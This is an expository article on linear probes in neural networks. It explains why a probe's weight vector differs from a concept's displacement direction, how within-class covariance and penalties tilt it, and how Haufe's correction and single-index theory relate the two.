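# When linear probes recover concept directions, and what data they need

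## What a linear probe measures and what a concept direction is

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations, leaving the network unchanged, to detect a concept. A concept is a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive or whether a photograph shows stripes. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights form a vector, w, with as many entries as h, which is several thousand in a modern language model.

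A concept's "direction" in a network can mean two things. The displacement direction, v, is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes and all else stays fixed. The read-out direction, u, is the direction whose inner product with the activation best gives the concept's value. Training a probe for accuracy pushes w towards u. Since w has the same shape as an activation, researchers treat it as a concept direction. They compare such vectors with one another, add them to activations to change a model's behaviour, and use them to estimate how much a concept matters to a prediction. To change only one concept, however, the added vector must point along v.

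### From accuracy scores to concept vectors

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as measuring instruments and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. At every layer they fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where W holds one weight vector per class, b holds the offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the probes' error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input and fell almost without interruption to 0.31 at the last block. They describe the probes as measuring only how well a linear boundary can separate the classes at a given depth, and they used the weights only to obtain that measurement.

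Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied the weight vector itself. To find a vector for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped objects (some of their experiments used 30 images) and a set of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and keeps the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They named it a concept activation vector, or CAV, and measured how a network's output for a class such as "zebra" changes when the activation moves along it. Their paper introduces the CAV as a vector "in the direction of the values" of the concept's examples, which sounds like v, but constructs it from a classifier, which gives something closer to u. The two definitions give the same vector only in special cases.

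This problem was already known in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a classifier trained on brain recordings can put large weights on sensors that pick up no signal from the mental process under study, so a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut in the wrong place. In their terms, which part of the probing literature still uses, v is the pattern and u is the filter.

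### Ways of fitting the vector

Probing starts from inputs with labels, y = +1 where the concept is present and y = −1 where it is absent. The inputs without the concept are the contrast examples. Common recipes for getting a vector out of them are:

- Logistic regression: choose w and b to make the labels most probable when P(y = +1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).
- Support vector machine: minimise the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)), plus λ‖w‖².
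- Ridge regression: minimise the average of (y − w·h − b)², plus λ‖w‖².
- Difference of means: subtract the mean activation of the contrast examples from the mean activation of the examples with the concept.

Here w·h is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ controls how heavily the fit penalises long weight vectors. Logistic regression usually has the same penalty. Every method except the difference of means produces a boundary, the hyperplane w·h + b = 0, which is perpendicular to w. The difference of means is the vector between the centres of the two groups.

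The covariance matrix of a set of activations is the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ, where m is their mean. It describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together. When computed over examples that share a label, it is called the within-class covariance, and it makes a classifier's w differ from the difference of means. Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. The alignment of an estimated direction is its cosine similarity with the target direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two are perpendicular.

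### The linear model of activations

All this presupposes that a concept has a direction at all. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum, to which Haufe and colleagues' version for brain signals adds a noise term:

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ + noise

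Each z is the value of one concept in the input (0 or 1 for a yes-or-no concept) and each v is a fixed vector. Switching the first concept from 0 to 1 adds v₁ to the activation, whatever the values of the other concepts. In principle, we can therefore measure a concept's v by subtracting the activations of two inputs that differ only in that concept. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls a concept linearly encoded when the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction, even if their lengths vary. For gender, "king" and "queen" are one pair and "man" and "woman" are another. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of next-word prediction, that the training objective and gradient descent together favour this structure.

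Real networks may not fully follow the formula. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model doesn't carry over to other concepts or models. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black versus white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a universal law,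 which seems the right way to treat the formula too.

### Two vectors for one concept

Garg and colleagues illustrate the gap between v and u with two concepts, whether a text is about cats and whether it is happy. Let h have just two entries and no noise, and let the displacement for cats be v₁ = (1, 0) and the displacement for happiness v₂ = (1, 1), which puts them 45 degrees apart. Then h = (z₁ + z₂, z₂), and there are four possible activations:

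| Text | h | v₁·h | u₁·h, with u₁ = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cats only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Happy only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The inner product with v₁ does not reliably detect cats. It also measures happiness, because v₁·v₂ is not zero, so it equals 1 for a happy text with no cats in it. To measure cats alone, we need a vector u₁ with u₁·v₂ = 0 and u₁·v₁ = 1, and the only one is (1, −1). This read-out direction for cats is perpendicular to the displacement for happiness and at 45 degrees to the displacement for cats. Its negative second weight subtracts happiness and does not mean that cats lower the second entry of h, which they leave unchanged. Haufe and colleagues' first example uses the same arithmetic. One sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, a second records the heartbeat alone, and the best classifier subtracts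 the second from the first.

Using u₁ in place of v₁ also causes errors. Adding v₁ to the activation of a text with neither property produces the activation of a cat text. Adding u₁ instead produces (1, −1), which has a read-out of 2 for cats and −1 for happiness, since the read-out vector for happiness is (0, 1).

In the plane, the alignment between v₁ and u₁ is the sine of the angle between the two displacements, so it is 1 at 90 degrees, 0.71 at 45 and 0.17 at 10. Turning v₂ therefore turns u₁, even though nothing about cats has changed. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes this point when it says that the weight vector mainly serves to cancel the "distractor", meaning whatever else varies in the data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes the same geometry for probes that detect whether a sentence is true, where u is perpendicular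 to the separating boundary and v is the direction from a statement's activation to that of its negation.

The relation also holds beyond the plane. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove a version for the last layer of a language model: the vector that changes one concept has zero inner product with the vector that measures any other concept free to vary independently of it. In high dimensions v and u can even be almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct activations in which v and u are almost perpendicular for every concept and all the v's point nearly the same way. Linear read-out still recovers each concept to within a small error as long as few are active at once. Their construction needs long vectors, because v and u nearly coincide if every v and u has length close to 1. But a long read-out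 vector magnifies noise, so with noisy activations the best u is a compromise between cancelling other concepts and staying short.

The angle between v and u also depends on the coordinates. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. But v₁ becomes (10, 0), u₁ becomes (0.1, −1), and their cosine drops from 0.71 to 0.10. In general, when a matrix A transforms the activations, a displacement v becomes Av and a probe vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*). Displacements and probe vectors are therefore different kinds of object, and the cosine between them depends on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues propose an inner product that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, and under it the two vectors coincide.

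How much this matters depends on where in the network the cosine is measured. Yao and colleagues show that the query and key vectors inside attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, allow such transformations freely. The same transformations do not change the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, so they give no reason to distrust a cosine measured there.

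### What later layers respond to

The rest of the network may use neither v nor u. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes g·h with g = (2, −1). This equals 2z₁ + z₂, a mixture of cats and happiness, and g is not parallel to v or u for either concept. If g = (0, 1) instead, the neuron responds only to happiness, even though a probe can still read cats from h without error.

Probes can pick up features that have no causal effect on the output, so *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text together, also tests directions by adding them to activations. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), adding the difference of means to activations fails to change the output when a layer contains the concept but the separating direction does not line up with the projection that turns activations into words.

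In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the directions that best detect a concept with those that best change it in three language models. They tested directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the difference of means, and held the side effect on unrelated text constant so that no direction could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering in every model, and steering favoured directions nearer the difference of means. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of means, so these results don't show that the model uses the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared once they matched the probing and steering texts.

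### Why high accuracy leaves the direction open

Many different hyperplanes can separate the same examples. For the four texts in the table, every direction from just below v₁ to 63 degrees below it separates the cat texts from the others. This range includes u₁, at 45 degrees. Probes along these directions all score 100%, but their alignment with v₁ ranges from almost 1 down to 0.45, so the direction a probe finds depends on the fitting method. A support vector machine with a very weak penalty picks the boundary with the widest gap, which gives the direction of u₁. If the four texts are equally common, the difference of means is (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0), which is exactly the displacement v₁. But v₁ cannot distinguish a cats-only text from a happy-only one, so it is a worse classifier than u₁.

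Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in trained image networks. They used concepts they controlled, such as a timestamp printed onto medical images, so they could measure the true displacement by comparing each image's activation with and without the concept. On three datasets, in a network with 13 convolutional layers, the weights of a support vector machine separated the examples better, but the difference of means aligned better with the true displacement at every layer.

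With thousands of dimensions, w can vary far more than in the plane without changing the scores. Given 60 examples and 4,000 entries in h, at least 3,940 independent directions are perpendicular to every example's activation, and adding any of them to w changes none of the 60 scores. A penalty on ‖w‖ removes these components, but it does so without any evidence about the concept. Kim and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on a random set of images still produces a CAV, even though there is no concept to find. In practice, the separation is also seldom perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy of CAV classifiers at 80–95% and note that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red".

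Perfect accuracy does not guarantee that v exists, because a linear classifier may distinguish a concept's values even if the concept has no consistent direction of change (*Do vision models know that three is three?*, 2026). Suppose the first entry of h depends only on cats, and introducing cats moves a happy text's activation by (1, 3) and a sad text's by (1, −3). A probe that uses only the first entry will always be correct, but there is no single displacement for its weight vector to match.

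## How covariance turns a probe away from the concept direction

Even if a concept has a consistent displacement direction v and a researcher has unlimited labelled examples, the weight vector of a classifier trained on them will usually point in a different direction from v. The within-class covariance causes this difference, and for a simple model of the activations we can calculate the weight vector's direction exactly.

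### The limit of an ideal probe

We assume that activations with the concept and activations of the contrast examples follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋, respectively, and the same within-class covariance S. The difference of means is d = μ₊ − μ₋. We also assume that nothing else that varies in the examples is related to the label, so the other variation averages out and d equals the concept direction v.

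By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an activation h comes from an example with the concept are

½(h − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₋) − ½(h − μ₊)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₊) + constant

where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S and the constant depends on how common the concept is. Both products contain the term hᵀS⁻¹h, which cancels because the classes share one covariance. What remains is linear in h:

dᵀS⁻¹h + constant

Logistic regression models the log-odds as w·h + b, so with enough data it converges to

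w = S⁻¹d

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove this result up to a scale factor in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements.

The direction S⁻¹d also follows without the Gaussian assumption if we judge a probe by how well its score, w·h, separates the classes. The gap between the two average scores is w·d, and the variance of the score within a class is wᵀSw. Whatever the distribution, the ratio (w·d)² / (wᵀSw) is largest when w points along S⁻¹d, which is known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Least-squares regression on the labels, without a penalty, gives the same direction. If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms in the log-odds no longer cancel and no linear probe is ideal. Least squares still converges to the direction S⁻¹d, but S is now the average of the two covariances, weighted by how common each class is.

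The difference of means converges to the displacement d, whatever the covariance S. Under these assumptions, S alone therefore explains any difference between a classifier's weights and d.

### Why tilting pays

Suppose activations have two entries, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so d = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so S has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). S⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), each divided by 0.36. Multiplying S⁻¹ by d gives w proportional to (1, −0.8).

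The second entry helps predict the noise in the first, although it carries no information about the concept by itself. When the second entry is 1 above its average, the first is on average 0.8 above its own, for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first removes this predictable part of the noise. The class averages stay 1 apart, while the variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.36 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. If the classes are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between their averages, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. But the probe's alignment with d falls to 1/√1.64, or 0.78, which is an angle of 39 degrees.

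When the variances are equal, as here, the alignment can't fall below 0.71 even if the correlation is close to 1, but it can when the variances differ. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are 3 apart in the first channel and identical in the second, and the second channel's variance is much lower (0.15 against 1.02). The second channel's fluctuations mirror those of the first on a smaller scale, so the classifier has to magnify them to cancel the noise. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the channel that carries no signal, and the alignment is 0.45. The score's correlation with the label is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

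### The truth direction

In a language model, the "noise" is often another concept. Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical dataset with the same geometry as the cat and happy texts, but with truth in place of cats and another feature in place of happiness. The difference of means recovers the truth direction, but logistic regression does not, even though the two features vary independently.

We can calculate the size of the tilt. Let the interfering feature have displacement f, let its value have variance c, and let every entry of h also carry independent noise with variance σ². Then S = σ²I + c·ffᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and S⁻¹v is proportional to

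v − [c(f·v) / (σ² + c‖f‖²)] f

The probe subtracts a multiple of f from v. The multiple is zero if f and v are perpendicular or if the feature doesn't vary in the examples, and it grows as the feature's variance increases relative to the noise.

For the cat texts, v = (1, 0) and f = (1, 1). If half the texts are happy, c is 0.25. Without noise, a least-squares probe is proportional to (1, −1), the read-out direction whose score is unaffected by happiness, and its alignment with v is 0.71. With σ² = 0.25, the probe is proportional to (2, −1) and the alignment rises to 0.89. With σ² = 1, it is proportional to (5, −1) and the alignment is 0.98. Noise reduces the benefit of removing happiness, because subtracting the second entry also adds that entry's noise to the score.

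In response, Marks and Tegmark propose two versions of a "mass-mean" probe. One scores a statement by its inner product with d. The other uses S⁻¹d instead, and they apply it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. They also explain the second version geometrically. Multiplying every activation by S^(−1/2) "whitens" the data, so that within a class every direction has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. With no shared noise to cancel, the difference of means in these coordinates is itself the best classifier. Translated back into the original coordinates, it becomes S⁻¹d.

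Their experiments used LLaMA-2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". On datasets other than the training set, probes that used d alone were about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model. So the covariance adjustment, which helps on data like the training set, improved accuracy little on other datasets in the larger models.

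### When the two directions agree

The vectors d and S⁻¹d are parallel exactly when d is an eigenvector of S, meaning that multiplying d by S only rescales it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof. If Sd = s·d for some number s, then S⁻¹d = d/s. Conversely, if S⁻¹d is a multiple of d, multiplying both by S shows that Sd is also a multiple of d.

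The condition holds when activations vary equally in all directions, but it can also hold when they don't. In the two-entry example, the eigenvectors of S are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2. A concept that raises both entries equally shifts the activations along the first eigenvector, so the classifier's weights align exactly with the displacement despite the correlation of 0.8. This contradicts Haufe and colleagues' statement that weights and pattern can agree only if the channels are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated entries don't guarantee agreement either. If their variances are 1 and 4, a displacement of (1, 1) produces weights proportional to (4, 1).

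How bad can the disagreement get? The answer depends on the condition number k, the largest variance of the activations in any direction divided by the smallest. Pham and colleagues prove that the cosine between d and S⁻¹d is at least 1/k. Their proof bounds the numerator and the denominator of the cosine separately, and no single d makes both as bad as possible when k exceeds 1. A classical result, the Kantorovich inequality, handles the two together and gives

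cos(d, S⁻¹d) ≥ 2√k / (1 + k)

This bound is tight because, for every S, some d attains it. The worst d combines the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest variance, each with a length proportional to the square root of its variance. In the example k is 9, so the published bound is 0.11 and the tight one is 0.6. The displacement (2, 1) attains 0.6, and the classifier's weights for it are proportional to (2, −1). The second weight is negative although the concept raises the second entry, so the sign of a weight need not match the direction in which the concept changes that entry.

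| Condition number k | Lower bound 1/k | Tight bound 2√k/(1 + k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 42 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The cosine is always positive, because dᵀS⁻¹d is positive for any invertible covariance, so an ideal probe is always less than 90 degrees from the concept direction. But the angle can be large when the condition number k is large, reaching up to 79 degrees at k = 100. Pham and colleagues describe the two directions as strongly aligned whenever k is bounded, but that holds only if the bound is small.

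### Turning weights back into a displacement

If covariance causes the tilt, multiplying by covariance should undo it. Haufe and colleagues compute the pattern that belongs to a weight vector as

a = Σw / Var(w·h)

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled, and the denominator only sets the length. Entry by entry, a is proportional to the covariance between the activation and the probe's score. An entry that the probe uses purely to cancel noise can have a large weight and still get a value of zero in a, because it doesn't move with the cleaned-up score.

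To see that this returns the difference of means, let p be the share of examples with the concept. Pooling the classes adds the variation between their means to the variation within them, so Σ = S + p(1 − p)ddᵀ. For the ideal probe,

ΣS⁻¹d = [1 + p(1 − p)dᵀS⁻¹d] d

as Sadeghi and Becker also write out. The bracket is a positive number, so the result is parallel to d. In the example with equally common classes, Σ has rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), and the spurious weight on the second entry disappears.

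Haufe and colleagues prove that, for centred data, a is the only vector for which the rest of the activation, h − a(w·h), is uncorrelated with the score. This holds whatever the score measures, so a probe that has learned to detect the colour red instead of stripes will yield the pattern for red. They note that the patterns are only as correct as the backward model (the probe) they come from.

For a yes-or-no concept, anyone with labelled activations can subtract one class mean from the other. The correction is more useful to someone who has a probe's weights but no labels, since estimating Σ requires only activations. It also works for concepts with graded values. Brain researchers still use it routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to classifiers trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity, then keeps only the magnitudes, because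 the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as which class gets which label.

### What a penalty does to the direction

Most probes have a penalty on the length of w, and the penalty changes the direction as well. For ridge regression the limit is

w proportional to (S + λI)⁻¹d

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Sadeghi and Becker built the directions for their comparison of probing and steering from this formula. When λ is zero, it gives the ideal classifier S⁻¹d. As λ grows, λI swamps S and the direction approaches d.

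The ridge formula divides the component of d along each eigenvector of S by s + λ, where s is the variance in that direction. Components with variance far below λ are all divided by nearly the same number, so differences in variance among them barely affect the probe. Components with variance far above λ still shrink relative to these. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, raising λ never reduces an ideal ridge probe's alignment with d, the difference of means.

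In the two-entry example the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)):

| λ | Weights proportional to | Alignment with d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 76% |
| 3 | (1, −0.2) | 0.98 | 72% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 1.00 | 70% |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 1 | 69% |

Haufe's correction is exact only for the top row. Multiplying the weights for λ = 3 by Σ gives (1.09, 0.6), which has an alignment of 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the uncorrected weights. Applying the correction to the difference of means itself lowers the alignment from 1 to 0.84. The correction reverses the full tilt caused by covariance, so it overshoots when the penalty has already removed most of that tilt. For a ridge probe, multiplying by Σ + λI instead gives the exact correction.

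The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per entry is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty of 1 would therefore produce almost exactly the difference of means in LLaMA but keep nearly all of the covariance adjustment in Gemma. Relative to that average variance, the λ that gave the best detection on held-out texts was similar across their three models, between about 0.3 and 3. The corresponding directions were still far from d, with cosines of 0.25–0.46 near the probe end of the range.

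Language-model activations have thousands of entries, and with fewer training examples than entries, the estimated S has no inverse. The training examples within each class then don't vary at all in some directions. As λ shrinks to 0, the ridge direction approaches the part of d that lies in those directions, rather than S⁻¹d. This part of d gives every training example of a class the same score, but only because the sample is too small to show any variation there. Logistic regression on separable examples likewise approaches the widest-gap boundary, rather than S⁻¹d, as its penalty shrinks to 0.

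### How large the gap is in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap for 150 trained probes. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks, from school arithmetic to spotting sarcasm. Each model first answered a question step by step. The researchers then inserted the activation at each generated word or word fragment into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run produced the right answer and "failed" otherwise.

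For each task, they trained a logistic-regression probe at each of three late layers of each model to tell recovering activations from failed ones. They standardised each entry of the activations, balanced the classes and chose the penalty by cross-validation. On held-out questions, the probes scored a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one 84% of the time in LLaMA and 80% in Qwen, averaged over the tasks at the middle of the three layers.

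They converted the weights back to the original units and compared three vectors: the weights, the pattern from Haufe's correction, and the difference of means.

| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
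| Difference of means, least similar pair of training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of 73 and 77 degrees. These probes work even though most of their length is perpendicular to the direction in which the classes differ on average. The tilt is much larger than in the two-entry example and agrees with the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment.

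The 0.99 similarity between the pattern and the difference of means follows largely from how the probe is fitted. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the two are parallel on the training data because the fit sets Σw equal to the covariance between activations and labels. For penalised logistic regression the match is only approximate, so the measurement shows that the approximation is good in practice and that the chosen penalties did not spoil the correction. It is not separate evidence that the difference of means is the concept's displacement. The two may differ here because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so the difference of means can include whatever else distinguishes early activations from late ones.

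The last three rows of the table concern stability. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions, but the weights in the least similar pair still differed by about 35 degrees. The covariance formula helps explain why, since multiplying by S⁻¹ enlarges the components of d along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Small errors there become large errors in w. Multiplying by Σ shrinks the same components, which makes the pattern stable but could let a few high-variance directions dominate it. Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to believe a vector is the right one.

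### When to keep the tilted vector

The tilt is an advantage for detecting a concept. Flagging false statements or estimating how positive a review is requires a score that varies with the concept and nothing else, and S⁻¹d provides one. Haufe and colleagues give the example of communicating with paralysed patients through a brain–computer interface, where accuracy matters and nobody needs to know which sensors carry the signal. "Correcting" the weights would make such a detector worse. In the two-entry example, it would undo the gain from 69% to 80%.

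The tilted probe can lose this advantage when the covariance changes. Suppose the correlation between the two entries drops from 0.8 to 0 in new data, while the concept still adds (1, 0). The probe still subtracts the second entry, which is no longer correlated with the noise in the first, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, accuracy falls to 62%. A probe along d stays at 69% throughout. This is a reason to use S⁻¹d on data like the training set and d alone on other data, as Marks and Tegmark did.

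## What variation in the examples determines the direction

The covariance formulas describe a concept that comes first: the input has it or lacks it, and its presence shifts the activation by v. With other labels the activation comes first. Mehrafarin and Konstas called an activation "recovering" if the model, given that activation, went on to produce the right answer, so the label depended on what the rest of the network computed from h. The simplest model of this case is

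y = f(u·h)

where f might return the number itself, for a graded concept, or compare it with a threshold, for a yes-or-no one. The label may also contain random errors, as long as they have nothing to do with the rest of h. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The read-out direction u is now part of what the label means, and whether a probe recovers it depends on how the examples vary.

### Directions in which the examples do not vary

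As in the case of 60 examples and 4,000 entries, w can change by any vector perpendicular to every example without changing the scores. With an offset b, the vector need only be perpendicular to the differences between examples. For instance, if the third entry of h is 5 in every example, raising the third weight by 100 and lowering b by 500 leaves every score the same. The rank of the centred data (the activations minus their mean) is the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. With n examples the rank is at most n − 1, and further examples raise it only if they add variation in a new independent direction.

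The fitting rule determines the components of w in directions along which the examples don't vary. A penalty on ‖w‖ sets these components to zero, which gives the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of the vectors that fit equally well. Gradient descent without a penalty does the same on centred data if it starts from w = 0, because every step adds a weighted sum of examples. If it starts from a random vector, the part of that vector lying in those directions stays in w. Which vector is shortest also depends on the units, so standardising the entries before the fit changes the solution. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights gives a different vector, with most entries zero. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes with each kind of penalty to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, and found them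 about equally accurate.

If a concept's value is exactly u·h plus a constant, where h is the activation, minimum-norm least squares recovers only the part of u that lies in the directions in which the example activations vary. If u is unrelated to those directions, the cosine similarity between the recovered direction and u is about √(r/D), where r is the number of independent directions of variation and D is the number of entries in h. For r = 100 and D = 8,192, this is 0.11. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations with 8,192 entries, although they still varied slightly in other directions.

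When the examples vary in every direction, least squares recovers u exactly. The vector u fits without error, and any other vector that did so would differ from u by a nonzero vector perpendicular to every difference between examples. No such vector exists, because those differences span the whole space. The activations can otherwise have any distribution, such as one cloud, several clusters or a curve that winds through all the dimensions.

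Directions in which the examples vary only slightly cause trouble once there is a penalty. Ridge regression multiplies the component of u along each eigenvector of the covariance Σ by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its component, while one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. The penalty therefore moves the probe away from u here, whereas it moved the classifier towards the displacement when the concept came first.

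Training without labels can also produce a probe that relies on a low-variance direction. Schouten and Bloem studied Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that trains on pairs of a statement and its negation. One term of its objective penalises pairs whose two probabilities of truth don't add up to 1, and a second rewards confident predictions. A vector along which no example varies satisfies the first term perfectly, because it gives every sentence a probability of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem removed all such directions from the data and fixed the length of w, but probes trained on the first term alone still reached only 58–74% accuracy on five datasets, against 87–100% for the full method. Without the second term, training tended to find directions along which the activations varied only slightly.

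### Thresholded labels

A threshold discards information. Activations with u·h = 0.1 and u·h = 10 get the same label, and a least-squares probe tries to give them the same score, which can turn w away from u even when the examples vary in every direction. For one family of distributions it doesn't. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) attributes the result for least squares to Brillinger, who published it in 1983. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), extended it to other losses. They assume that:

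- the label depends on h only through u·h, apart from unrelated random errors;
- the loss is convex in the score w·h + b, as squared error, logistic loss and the support vector machine's loss all are;
- the expected loss reaches its minimum at some finite w;
- for every w, the average of w·h among examples that share a value of u·h is a linear function of that value.

Then, with unlimited examples, the best-fitting w is a multiple of u, whatever the function f.

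The proof compares an arbitrary probe with one that points along u. It first groups the examples by their value of u·h. Within a group, the label is unrelated to anything else in h, so differences between the probe's scores are noise. For a convex loss, replacing each score with the group's average can't raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). By the last assumption, the averaged score is a constant plus a multiple of u·h, so it is the score of a linear probe along u. For every probe, then, some probe along u does at least as well. If the loss is strictly convex and the activations vary in every direction, no probe in another direction does as well as the best one along u.

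The last assumption holds for elliptical distributions, such as the Gaussian and the heavier-tailed t distribution, in which activations of equal probability density form ellipsoids around the mean. *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* (2015) points out that the assumption only needs to hold for the particular u in question.

The theorem has a few gaps that matter for probes. The multiple of u can be zero. For example, if the label is "yes" when u·h lies between −1 and 1 and the activations are symmetric around 0, the least-squares weights are all zero. This doesn't happen when the label switches from "no" to "yes" at a single threshold, because a label that only rises with u·h correlates with it. The theorem doesn't cover penalised fits, because the replacement probe along u may have a longer weight vector than the original unless the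 activations vary equally in all directions. Logistic regression on error-free labels breaks the third assumption, because the loss keeps falling as w grows. With unlimited Gaussian examples, w still turns towards u, because only that direction separates the classes perfectly.

There is only limited evidence that real activations come close enough to an elliptical distribution. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that probe scores on language-model activations were largely Gaussian within each class. They explain that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to be close to Gaussian, even when the data are not. *A Consistent and Scalable Algorithm for Best Subset Selection* (2023) calls the linear-average condition approximately true of many high-dimensional datasets. But the theorem needs the projection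 onto u to have a linear relation to the other projections, and Gaussian scores don't guarantee that. These general tendencies also may not apply to u, which is not a typical direction because the researcher chose the examples to differ along it.

Small departures from an elliptical distribution cause little error, as Duan and Li (1991) proved for a related estimator in *Slicing Regression*. The error can be large when the relation between directions is curved, a problem that Li (1997) named nonlinear confounding in *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression*. Activations that lie along a curve could cause this problem, as could activations that cluster by task, which Azizian and colleagues found.

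### What the difference of means gives

For a yes-or-no label, multiplying the weights of an unpenalised least-squares probe by Σ gives a multiple of the difference of means d, as in Haufe's correction. When the theorem applies, those weights point along u, so

d proportional to Σu

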